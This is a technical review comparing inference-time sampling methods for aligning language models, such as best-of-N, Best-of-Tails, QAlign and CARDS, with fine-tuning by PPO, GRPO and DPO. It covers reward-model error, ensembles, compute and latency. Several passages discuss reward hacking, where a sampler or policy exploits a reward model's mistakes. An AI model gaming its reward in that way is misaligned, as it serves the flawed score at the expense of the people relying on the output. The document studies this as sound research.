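### Best-of-Tails

A cautious tilt wastes good reward models. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the degree of caution separately for each prompt. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they multiply the base probability by

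$$\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

This becomes the exponential tilt as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and it is linear at $\alpha=2$. The family comes from penalising the Tsallis divergence, which includes the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences as special cases.

The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how many responses score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues assume that the probability of scoring within $u$ of the maximum is roughly $u^{1/\kappa}$. When $\kappa$ is large, which they call a heavy tail, many responses have nearly perfect scores, and when it is small (a light tail), few do. They compare the tilts using an upper bound on regret, which is the sampling error plus the distortion minus the gain in score. With a heavy tail, the exponential tilt's distortion grows like $1/\beta^2$ as $\beta$ shrinks, while the linear tilt's stays bounded. With a light tail, both tilts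 distort the distribution about equally, and the exponential one gains slightly more. They therefore recommend tilting cautiously when high scores are common and aggressively when they are rare.

The algorithm estimates $\kappa$ from the top $K$ of its $N$ scores, using the Hill estimator from the statistics of extreme values:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

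Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score, $K$ is about $\sqrt N$, and $\kappa_0$ is a reference value such as the median estimate across prompts. The algorithm then picks one of the $N$ candidates with probability proportional to its multiplier.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on the same three benchmarks with base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. As $N$ rose from 1 to 1,024, best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, and InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and did not decline as the first two methods did. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for which another reward model served as the true reward.

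The early levelling-off may be partly due to their formula for the linear tilt, InferenceTimePessimism, which omits the constant $\lambda$ that the original subtracts from each score. Without $\lambda$, the multiplier is proportional to the score for every $\beta$, so a response that scores 1 never gets more than twice the multiplier of one that scores 0.5. The original can tilt as strongly as one likes, because $\lambda$ rises as $\beta$ falls. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they compared Best-of-Tails with a weaker method than the original.

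A more basic limitation is that $\hat\kappa$ is computed from the proxy scores alone. In the three-response example, these scores are the same whether C's true reward is 3 or 0, so the rule treats both cases identically. Being aggressive when high scores are rare is right only in the first case. Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, that their formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic, and that score distributions with several peaks can cause errors.

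### How errors enter the exponential tilt

The exponential tilt is sensitive to a rare large error because errors in the score become factors in the probability. Let $\pi_g^*$ be the target one would get from the true reward, and let $e(y)=r(y)-g(y)$ be the error. Then

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_g^*(y)\,\exp\!\big(e(y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reward model makes the same error on every response, the error cancels. Otherwise, the odds between two responses are off by a factor of $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues express the resulting loss in true reward exactly, as a covariance under the base model that contains this factor, and conclude that the effect of reward error grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

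The change in odds describes the distortion better than the loss does, because the loss cannot exceed the range of the true reward. In the example, the error multiplies C's odds by 20 at $\beta=1$, by 403 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 163,000 at $\beta=0.25$. The corresponding losses, compared with a correct reward model, are 0.06, 0.44 and 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The loss can also be negative. A reward model that doubles every true reward has large errors, but using it is equivalent to halving $\beta$, which raises the expected true reward while also increasing the KL.

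Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use an error measure that reflects this sensitivity:

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{(r(y)-g(y))^2}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For large $\beta$ this measure is close to the mean squared error, and as $\beta$ goes to zero it approaches the largest squared error on any response. In the example these extremes are 0.09 and 9, and at $\beta=1$ the measure is already 4.41. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still be unsafe for strong tilting. Aminian and colleagues also find, in theory and in experiments, that softening best-of-N reduces over-optimisation, especially with a poor reward model. In the example, though, soft best-of-N at $\beta=1$ approaches 0.467 as $N$ grows, which is much better than best-of-1,000 but much worse than best-of-10, so softening helps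 most when one would otherwise draw too many responses.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for the exponential tilt. They bound the difference in true reward between $\pi_g^*$ and $\pi^*$ by the product of the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation of the true reward, and a constant that depends on $\beta$. They then consider $n$ reward models from independent training runs, whose scores are bounded and equal the true reward on average for every response. Averaging their scores divides the typical error by $\sqrt n$, so the expected true reward approaches that of $\pi_g^*$ at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

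Suppose a single model's score for C is correct on average but varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3. At $\beta=1$, an overestimate of one standard deviation multiplies C's weight by 20. Averaging nine models reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the factor to 2.7, and averaging 100 reduces them to 0.3 and 1.35. Because the errors are divided by $\beta$, halving $\beta$ requires four times as many models to keep the same factor.

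This result depends mostly on the assumption that the models are right on average. Reward models often learn from the same annotators or the same preference data. If those annotators tend to prefer confident answers, every model will learn to overrate confident answers, and training more models will reproduce the preference. If each model's error is $b(y)$ plus independent noise, where $b$ is the bias that all the models share, averaging removes the noise and leaves $b$, so the sampler converges to $\pi_g^*$ tilted by $\exp(b/\beta)$. If every model in the example scores C around 3, averaging a thousand of them still gives a true reward of 0.467. The models will also agree closely about C, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

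Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, but they identify one possible source. The comparisons used to train reward models record which response people preferred but not by how much. The size of a score can therefore be badly wrong even when the training loss is as low as possible, and the exponential tilt depends on that size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not test ensembles in their experiments, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded from experiments in 2023 that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

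Wang and colleagues give a formula for the intermediate case, where errors are partly shared. Each of $m$ models scores the correct answer to a two-way question above the wrong one by 1 on average, with variance $\sigma^2$ across questions and correlation $\eta$ between any two models. Choosing the answer with the higher total score is then correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

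where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, one model is right 84.1% of the time. Ten uncorrelated models are right 99.9% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 ten models reach only 91.1%, and no number of models exceeds 92.1%.

### Calibrating against known answers

Wang and colleagues' own method uses some true rewards to decide how far to trust each model. They start by changing the target to

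$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)^{a}\,\exp(r(y)/\beta),$$

which combines the power distribution with the reward tilt. Raising $a$ above 1 is called tempering. In the example, $a=2$ raises the best attainable true reward from 0.475 to 0.607, because C is rare. It would suppress C just as much if C deserved its score.

In the general version, a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), the target is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i\omega_i s_i(y))$. Each $s_i$ is either a reward score or a language model's log-probability, and the weights $\omega_i$ may be negative. The algorithm samples from this target approximately by drawing candidates from one of the language models and applying soft best-of-N to the combined score minus that model's log-probability. It subtracts the log-probability because the candidates already follow that model's distribution. To set the weights, it draws candidates for a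 small set of prompts, obtains the candidates' true rewards, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the estimated true reward.

An experiment on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images, paired a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy the researchers could control. The vision-language model alone was correct 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when its most likely answer was always chosen. With weights fitted on 200 questions, the combination generally matched or beat both models. When the researchers kept the reward's weight from going negative, accuracy fell back to the vision-language model's own level as the reward model got worse. When they allowed negative weights, accuracy rose again for reward models below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, because reversing a score that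 reliably favours wrong answers makes it useful.

The GSM8K experiment pooled four small language models, using their average log-probability per token as scores. These are percentages correct, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates, with the first column giving the model that generated the candidates:

| | Single response | Best-of-N, best score | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
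| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Calibration improves on the best single scoring rule by one to three points for the three weaker generators and not at all for Phi-3.5-mini. A single response from Phi-3.5-mini is also more accurate than the responses the pool selects from the weaker models' candidates, so using the strongest model would be better here. Wang and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept, and the results show that a few hundred known answers can be enough to identify an unreliable reward model. However, the calibrated weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't correct an error that affects only a few prompts.

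### When the reward has to be learned

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) drop the assumption that a reward model is given. They ask which kinds of true reward one can learn from labelled responses well enough to choose good responses to new prompts.

In this setting, each response is either good or bad, and the true reward is an unknown function from a known class. On nearly every prompt, the base model produces a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner receives $m$ prompts, each with $k$ base-model responses labelled good or bad. On a new prompt, it must pick a good response from $k$ unlabelled candidates with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. About $\frac1\gamma\log\frac1\epsilon$ candidates are enough to include a good one with that probability, which is 47 for $\gamma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The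 remaining question is whether the learner can identify a good candidate after training on a finite number of labelled prompts.

The answer depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension of the class. Given $d$ pairs of responses, with each pair answering one prompt, there are $2^d$ ways to label one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the class contains a matching reward function for every labeling, then labels for some pairs give no information about the others. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set of pairs exists. They prove that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The learning procedure trains a comparator for pairs of responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

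Suppose a response is good exactly when its length is below some unknown limit. If only one of two responses is good, it must be the shorter one, so the dimension is 0. One can therefore return the shortest candidate without training or knowing the limit. If the limit could be either a maximum or a minimum, the dimension is 1, and a single pair with one good and one bad response shows which it is. If the class contains every possible reward function and there are infinitely many prompts or responses, the dimension is infinite, and labels on past responses give no information about new ones.

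The theorem requires the true reward to belong to the class of functions the reward model can represent. The shared bias that averaging cannot remove can violate this requirement, for example when no function in the class distinguishes correct answers from merely confident ones. The theory also covers only binary rewards, so it applies most directly to tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and code, and not yet to graded human preferences.

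## How sampling compares with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and sampling can aim at the same distribution $\pi^*$. Fine-tuning does the extra computation once, during training, and each later response takes no more compute than one from the base model, whereas sampling requires extra computation for every prompt. Statisticians call the first approach amortised inference, because it spreads one large computation over all later uses. Faria and Smith argue that it also loses accuracy, because a single set of weights has to approximate a different target for every prompt, so training sacrifices accuracy on individual prompts to do well on average.

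### One set of weights for every prompt

Write $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the fine-tuned model's distribution over responses to a prompt $x$. Maximising the regularised objective over all training prompts is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Fine-tuning optimizes an average over prompts, which can hide a poor fit on rare ones. Suppose a model can answer directly or cautiously, and the base model does each half the time. On nine prompts in ten, the direct answer has a reward of 1 and the cautious one 0. On the tenth, the rewards are reversed. With $\beta=1$, the target distribution answers directly 73% of the time on common prompts and 27% on rare ones. If the fine-tuned network cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, its best average fit is to answer directly 69% of the time on both. This is close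 to the target on common prompts, but further from it than the base model on rare ones. Soft best-of-4, which treats each prompt separately, answers rare prompts directly 32% of the time.

Large networks can distinguish most prompts, so the loss is usually smaller than this. It may still matter when the targets differ a lot. In the infilling test by Zhao and colleagues, where one network handled 2,000 endings, every method stayed much further from the target than in the single-prompt story test. The tasks differ in other ways, so sharing the network explains only part of this gap.

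Limited capacity is one source of error in fine-tuning. Training can also fail to find the network's best weights, and the fine-tuned model can behave badly on prompts unlike those in training. For example, GRPO training on mathematics made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for fine-tuning that makes its requirements explicit. The target there is not $\pi^*$ but an ideal model $\rho$ that reveals itself through people's choices. People prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

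$$\frac{\rho(a)^\gamma}{\rho(a)^\gamma+\rho(b)^\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the ideal probabilities affect preferences. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model that best explains $n$ observed preferences, out of a finite set $\Pi$ of models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\le\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

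The coefficient $C_\Pi$ is small when the responses that people compared resemble those the ideal model would give. The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains $\rho$ and that training finds the best member of $\Pi$, so it does not account for errors from limited model capacity or imperfect optimisation. The bound again applies to an average over prompts from the training distribution, while the theorems for best-of-N and SMC hold for each prompt.

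For a large network, the $1/n$ rate is also less useful than it looks. Eight billion weights stored in 16 bits each allow so many possible models that $\ln|\Pi|$ is about $8.9\times10^{10}$. With the 271,000 preference pairs used to fine-tune one version of Tülu 3 8B, the second fraction alone is about 330,000.

A sampler that uses only the base model and a given reward has no weights to fit, so its errors come from limited compute and poor coverage. But SMC with learned look-ahead values trains one value network for many prompts, so it also has the errors of fine-tuning, although using more particles can correct some of them.

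### Can training reach what sampling cannot?

A sampler can't return what the base model almost never produces. Training seems to escape this limit, because each new round of samples comes from a model that training has already improved.

Suppose a response consists of ten independent choices, the base model makes each one well with probability 0.1, and the reward is the number of good choices. The base model makes all ten well with probability one in ten billion, and the best of 1,000 samples has about five good choices on average. Now suppose the model is fine-tuned in rounds, each time to imitate its own best-of-8 responses. If each round perfectly reproduces the success rates of those responses, the average number of good choices rises from 1 to 2.5, 4.5, 6.7, 8.7 and 9.9 over five rounds.

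This works because the reward gives partial credit, which a sampler can also use. A sampler that scores each choice as it appears and redraws the bad ones needs about 100 single-choice draws in total. If only a perfect response earned a reward, neither method would make progress, since eight draws would almost never include one and there would be no good response to train on. The final model also has a KL divergence of about 22 from the base model, much more than a target with moderate $\beta$ would allow.

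One advantage of fine-tuning over sampling is that the model can apply what it learns on one prompt to others, whereas a sampler that starts afresh on every prompt cannot. If the model discovers a method on an easy problem, training can make it more likely to try that method on a hard one, where the base model would hardly ever have tried it.

### Distance from the best possible trade-off

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N with the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO by plotting reward gain against KL from the base model. They drew the best possible trade-off on the same chart, using their covariance formula with 10,000 base-model responses per prompt and values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10.

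The summarisation test used Pythia-1B, which had already learned from example summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size trained on human comparisons. The safety test used a version of Zephyr-7B trained on example conversations, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For best-of-N, the researchers varied $N$ from 1 to 10,000. For each training method they tried 13 combinations of settings on safety and 15 on summarisation, and plotted the run with the highest gain among those with a smooth learning curve. These are the largest gains within the range of KL that the curve covers:

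| | Safety, Zephyr-7B | Summarisation, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.187 |

Two noisier PPO runs on summarisation reached 0.212 and 0.214. Best-of-N was on or near the curve at every KL, and both training methods were well below it.

When a model and the target $\pi^*$ have the same KL from the base model, the gap in reward between them equals $\beta$ times the model's KL from $\pi^*$. If rewards are normally distributed, a model that gets a fraction $f$ of the achievable gain at a KL of $K$ from the base model is therefore at a KL of $2K(1-f)$ from the target. At $K=5$, a model with 75% of the gain would be at a KL of 2.5 from the target, while best-of-N would get 94% of the gain and be at 0.6.

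Theory predicts that best-of-N should do this well. For normal rewards, it gets 91% of the achievable gain at $N=4$ and 95% at $N=10{,}000$.

At the high-KL end, though, best-of-N agrees with the curve partly because of how the curve is estimated. When $\beta$ is tiny, the estimate gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses, so the estimated limit is roughly the average score of best-of-10,000. The estimated KL cannot exceed $\log 10{,}000=9.21$, and the safety curve ends at 9.14. The true limit there is probably higher, by about 11% if rewards are normally distributed. This doesn't affect the middle of the curve, and it makes the training methods look better than they are.

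Best-of-N's advantage requires a lot of computation per response. If scores were normally distributed, best-of-N would need roughly 440 samples per response to match GRPO's gain on safety and 250 to match it on summarisation. It would need 20 to match the plotted PPO run on summarisation. The trained models achieve these gains with one sample. KL doesn't measure computation, so the chart doesn't show which method uses less.

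Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the gap points to a structural limitation of current reinforcement-learning methods, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. PPO was very sensitive to its settings, with maximum gains between 0.92 and 2.08 on safety and between 0.01 and 0.21 on summarisation, so better tuning might close part of its gap. GRPO varied much less on safety, from 1.89 to 2.12, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation there. Training the same networks to imitate best-of-N would be a useful test, because if they came close to the curve, capacity would not be the problem. The models are also small by current standards, and the result may not hold for large models trained for much longer.

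### What other judges make of the gains

In the chart, the same reward model guides each method and measures its success, so a method that efficiently exploits the reward model's mistakes looks good. Li and colleagues scored responses with the guiding reward model and also asked two other language models to rate them, so their results give some idea of how much this matters.

Their sampler, CARDS, builds a response from segments, each ending where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token. They compared it with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without training a separate reward model. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness:

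| | Guiding reward model | GPT-4's rating | Claude 3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 7B** | | | |
| Base model | 5.80 | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| PPO | 6.10 | 5.76 | 6.81 |
| DPO | 6.01 | 5.52 | 6.59 |
| Best-of-N | 7.65 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| CARDS | 8.30 | 6.28 | 7.14 |
| **Mistral 7B** | | | |
| Base model | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| PPO | 6.59 | 7.38 | 7.83 |
| DPO | 5.23 | 7.25 | 7.59 |
| Best-of-N | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
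| CARDS | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Most of the extra reward that sampling achieves here isn't matched by higher quality scores from the other two judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3. The guiding reward model scores best-of-N far above PPO on both base models, but the other judges put them about level, with GPT-4 scoring best-of-N slightly higher and Claude 3 scoring PPO slightly higher. CARDS beats PPO and DPO by every measure in the table, but with Mistral its gain over the base model is 4.8 times PPO's according to the reward model and only 1.8 times according to GPT-4.

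In direct comparisons using Llama, GPT-4 rated CARDS at least as good as PPO 64% of the time and at least as good as DPO 79% of the time. Claude 3 did so 60% and 83% of the time. These percentages count ties in favour of CARDS. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score about 62%, so CARDS may have no real advantage over PPO.

Li and colleagues also state that CARDS outperforms all the other methods on safety, but their figures are mixed. With Mistral, CARDS reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the AdvBench test to 63%, compared with 70% for PPO and 76% for DPO. On a second set of harmful requests, CARDS tied with DPO at 82%, and GPT-4 gave DPO's responses better safety scores on both sets. With Llama, more than 90% of harmful requests succeeded whichever method was used.

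The fine-tuned Llama models produced less varied text. The diversity score fell from 0.704 for the base model to 0.608 with PPO and 0.499 with DPO, while coherence hardly changed. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can collapse a distribution, although a stronger tilt could also lower the score.

### QAlign against a model trained with DPO

The comparison by Faria and Smith comes closest to a test of the two approaches on equal terms. The Tülu 3 project published its 8-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, together with a reward model trained on the same preference data. They ran QAlign on the version before DPO, and took a majority vote over ordinary samples from the version after it. Both used 1,024 samples per question:

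| | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO with voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

DPO is ahead on three of the five benchmarks, each by less than a point. QAlign's higher average comes mostly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 70.9 and 70.7. QAlign's 2.2-point lead on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500, about the size of the sampling error in a single score.

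With a large budget, QAlign roughly matches the fine-tuned DPO model. With a small budget, the DPO model has the lower average error, according to Faria and Smith, but it stops improving sooner as the budget grows. QAlign can also use the reward model on every question, which the DPO model can't do. Running QAlign on the DPO model, or weighting the DPO model's votes by reward, would show whether combining the two approaches works better than either alone.

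### When training pays for itself

Faria and Smith estimate that the DPO training took about $1.75\times10^{19}$ floating-point operations. One sampling budget they report for the grade-school mathematics problems is $2^8\times10^{12.56}$, or about $9.3\times10^{14}$, operations per problem. At that rate, sampling has used as much compute as the training after about 19,000 prompts.

The break-even point depends heavily on the length of the chain. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about $1.6\times10^{10}$ operations per token, two for each weight. QAlign regenerates half a response per step on average, and a reward model of the same size has to read the new half. Suppose responses have 300 tokens and the alternative is a single response from the DPO model, ignoring the cost of reading the prompt:

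| Steps per prompt | Operations per prompt | Prompts until DPO has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $8.2\times10^{13}$ | 230,000 |
| 128 | $6.2\times10^{14}$ | 28,000 |
| 1,024 | $4.9\times10^{15}$ | 3,600 |

A popular service handles that many prompts very quickly, so it should fine-tune if compute is the only concern. A researcher with a few hundred questions should sample.

The case for sampling is weaker than these figures suggest, because someone has to train the reward model. That training takes a forward and a backward pass over every response in the preference data. DPO takes the same passes plus a forward pass through the frozen base model. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training a reward model of the same size takes about three-quarters as much compute as training the DPO model. If the developer has to train the reward model, DPO makes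 up the difference in training compute after about 900 prompts at 1,024 steps.

In the benchmark comparison, however, DPO never makes up for the compute used to train it, because generating 1,024 full responses takes about as many operations as generating 1,024 half responses and scoring them. If a developer plans to vote over a thousand samples anyway, DPO adds training compute and saves none on each question.

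### Teaching a model to imitate a sampler

A compromise between sampling and fine-tuning is to run a compute-intensive sampler during training and teach the model to match its distribution with a single draw. BoNBoN and BOND, both from 2024, and variational best-of-N do this with best-of-N sampling.

The simplest version collects best-of-N winners for many prompts and fine-tunes the model to predict them. This minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_N$ is the best-of-N distribution. When each individual response has low probability, $\pi_N$ is the target for the reward $\log F$ with $\beta=1/(N-1)$, where $F$ is a response's rank among base-model responses. Minimising the KL in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_N)$, is therefore equivalent to maximising the KL-regularised reinforcement learning objective for that reward. The trainer has to estimate $F$ from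 base-model samples. With 32 samples for a prompt, every response that beats all of them gets the same estimated rank, so the reward does not favour the best of these responses.

Jiao and colleagues propose a similar method for $\pi^*$ that avoids reinforcement learning. They draw responses from the base model and train on all of them, weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. With many samples, this minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. However, $Z$ is unknown. If the trainer estimates it by averaging over $n$ draws for the same prompt, the weights become the selection probabilities of soft best-of-n, and the model learns that distribution, including the errors caused by the sampler's limited budget, instead of $\pi^*$. In the three-response example with $n=4$ and $\beta=1$, it would learn to return C with probability 0.032 instead of 0.119, however many times one repeated the procedure.

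Training a network to imitate best-of-N also brings back the errors of fine-tuning and removes the cap of $N$ on the probability ratio. If the network puts 1% of its probability on junk and is otherwise perfect, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\|\pi_\theta)$ rises by only 0.01, however implausible the junk is. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, penalises junk heavily but adds little for missing responses. In the example, it rises by only 0.127 if the network never produces C and otherwise keeps the target's proportions.

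A fine-tuned model needs only one draw per response, but the developer can no longer adjust $N$ for a particular prompt and has to retrain the model whenever the reward model changes.

### Dividing the work

Developers don't have to choose only one approach. Suppose fine-tuning reaches the target for $\beta_1$ exactly, and a sampler then tilts the fine-tuned model with strength $\beta_2$, using the same reward. The exponents add, so the result is the base model tilted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ with

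$$\frac1\beta=\frac1{\beta_1}+\frac1{\beta_2}.$$

Sampling from a fine-tuned model instead of the base model can take far fewer draws. In the three-response example, reaching $\beta=0.5$ by rejection sampling from the base model takes 58.7 draws on average. If fine-tuning has already reached $\beta=1$, the remaining tilt also has strength 1, and rejection sampling needs only 4.9 draws. Real fine-tuning is never exact, however, and its errors carry over to the sampler's output. The sampler also cannot recover a response that training has eliminated, because it can only draw what the fine-tuned model still produces.

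Both Monteiro Paes and colleagues and Faria and Smith start from models that had already learned from examples to follow instructions or write summaries. Their results therefore compare methods for the last step of alignment and don't show that sampling could replace fine-tuning altogether.

### Latency, access and control

Users care more about waiting time than total computation. With enough hardware, best-of-N can generate all its responses in parallel, in about the time it takes to generate one. QAlign is much slower because its steps run one after another. With 300-token responses, 1,024 steps generate about 154,000 tokens, which would take 26 minutes at 100 tokens per second. Storing the model's intermediate results for the unchanged part of the text saves computation but doesn't remove this delay.

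CARDS took 45 seconds per response with Llama and 29 with Mistral, compared with about 141 for best-of-N with 20 candidates. Li and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 70%. But the best-of-N timing is roughly 18 model calls per second, which suggests that the candidates ran one at a time. At that speed, 20 candidates in parallel would finish a 128-token response in about seven seconds. CARDS still makes far fewer model calls in total, with 873 per response for Llama against 2,580 for best-of-N, while a fine-tuned model would need 128. Li and colleagues acknowledge that several CARDS responses are hard to process together because their segments end at different points.

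Sampling makes it easy to change the reward. A company could run one base model for all its customers and give each a different reward model, or a different weighting of several. Faria and Smith offer this flexibility as a reason to sample, though their experiments don't test it. The break-even figures apply to each customer separately, so fine-tuning a model for one customer is worthwhile only if that customer sends enough prompts.

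Best-of-N, like QAlign, can run on models whose weights are private, since it needs only complete responses. CARDS needs the next-token probabilities to find where its segments end, and fine-tuning needs either the weights or a provider willing to do the training. Faria and Smith tested QAlign only on models with open weights.

For models with open weights, sampling gives the developer much less control over misuse than fine-tuning does. The sampler is separate software, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the base model without it. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, but this protection is weak too. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it.
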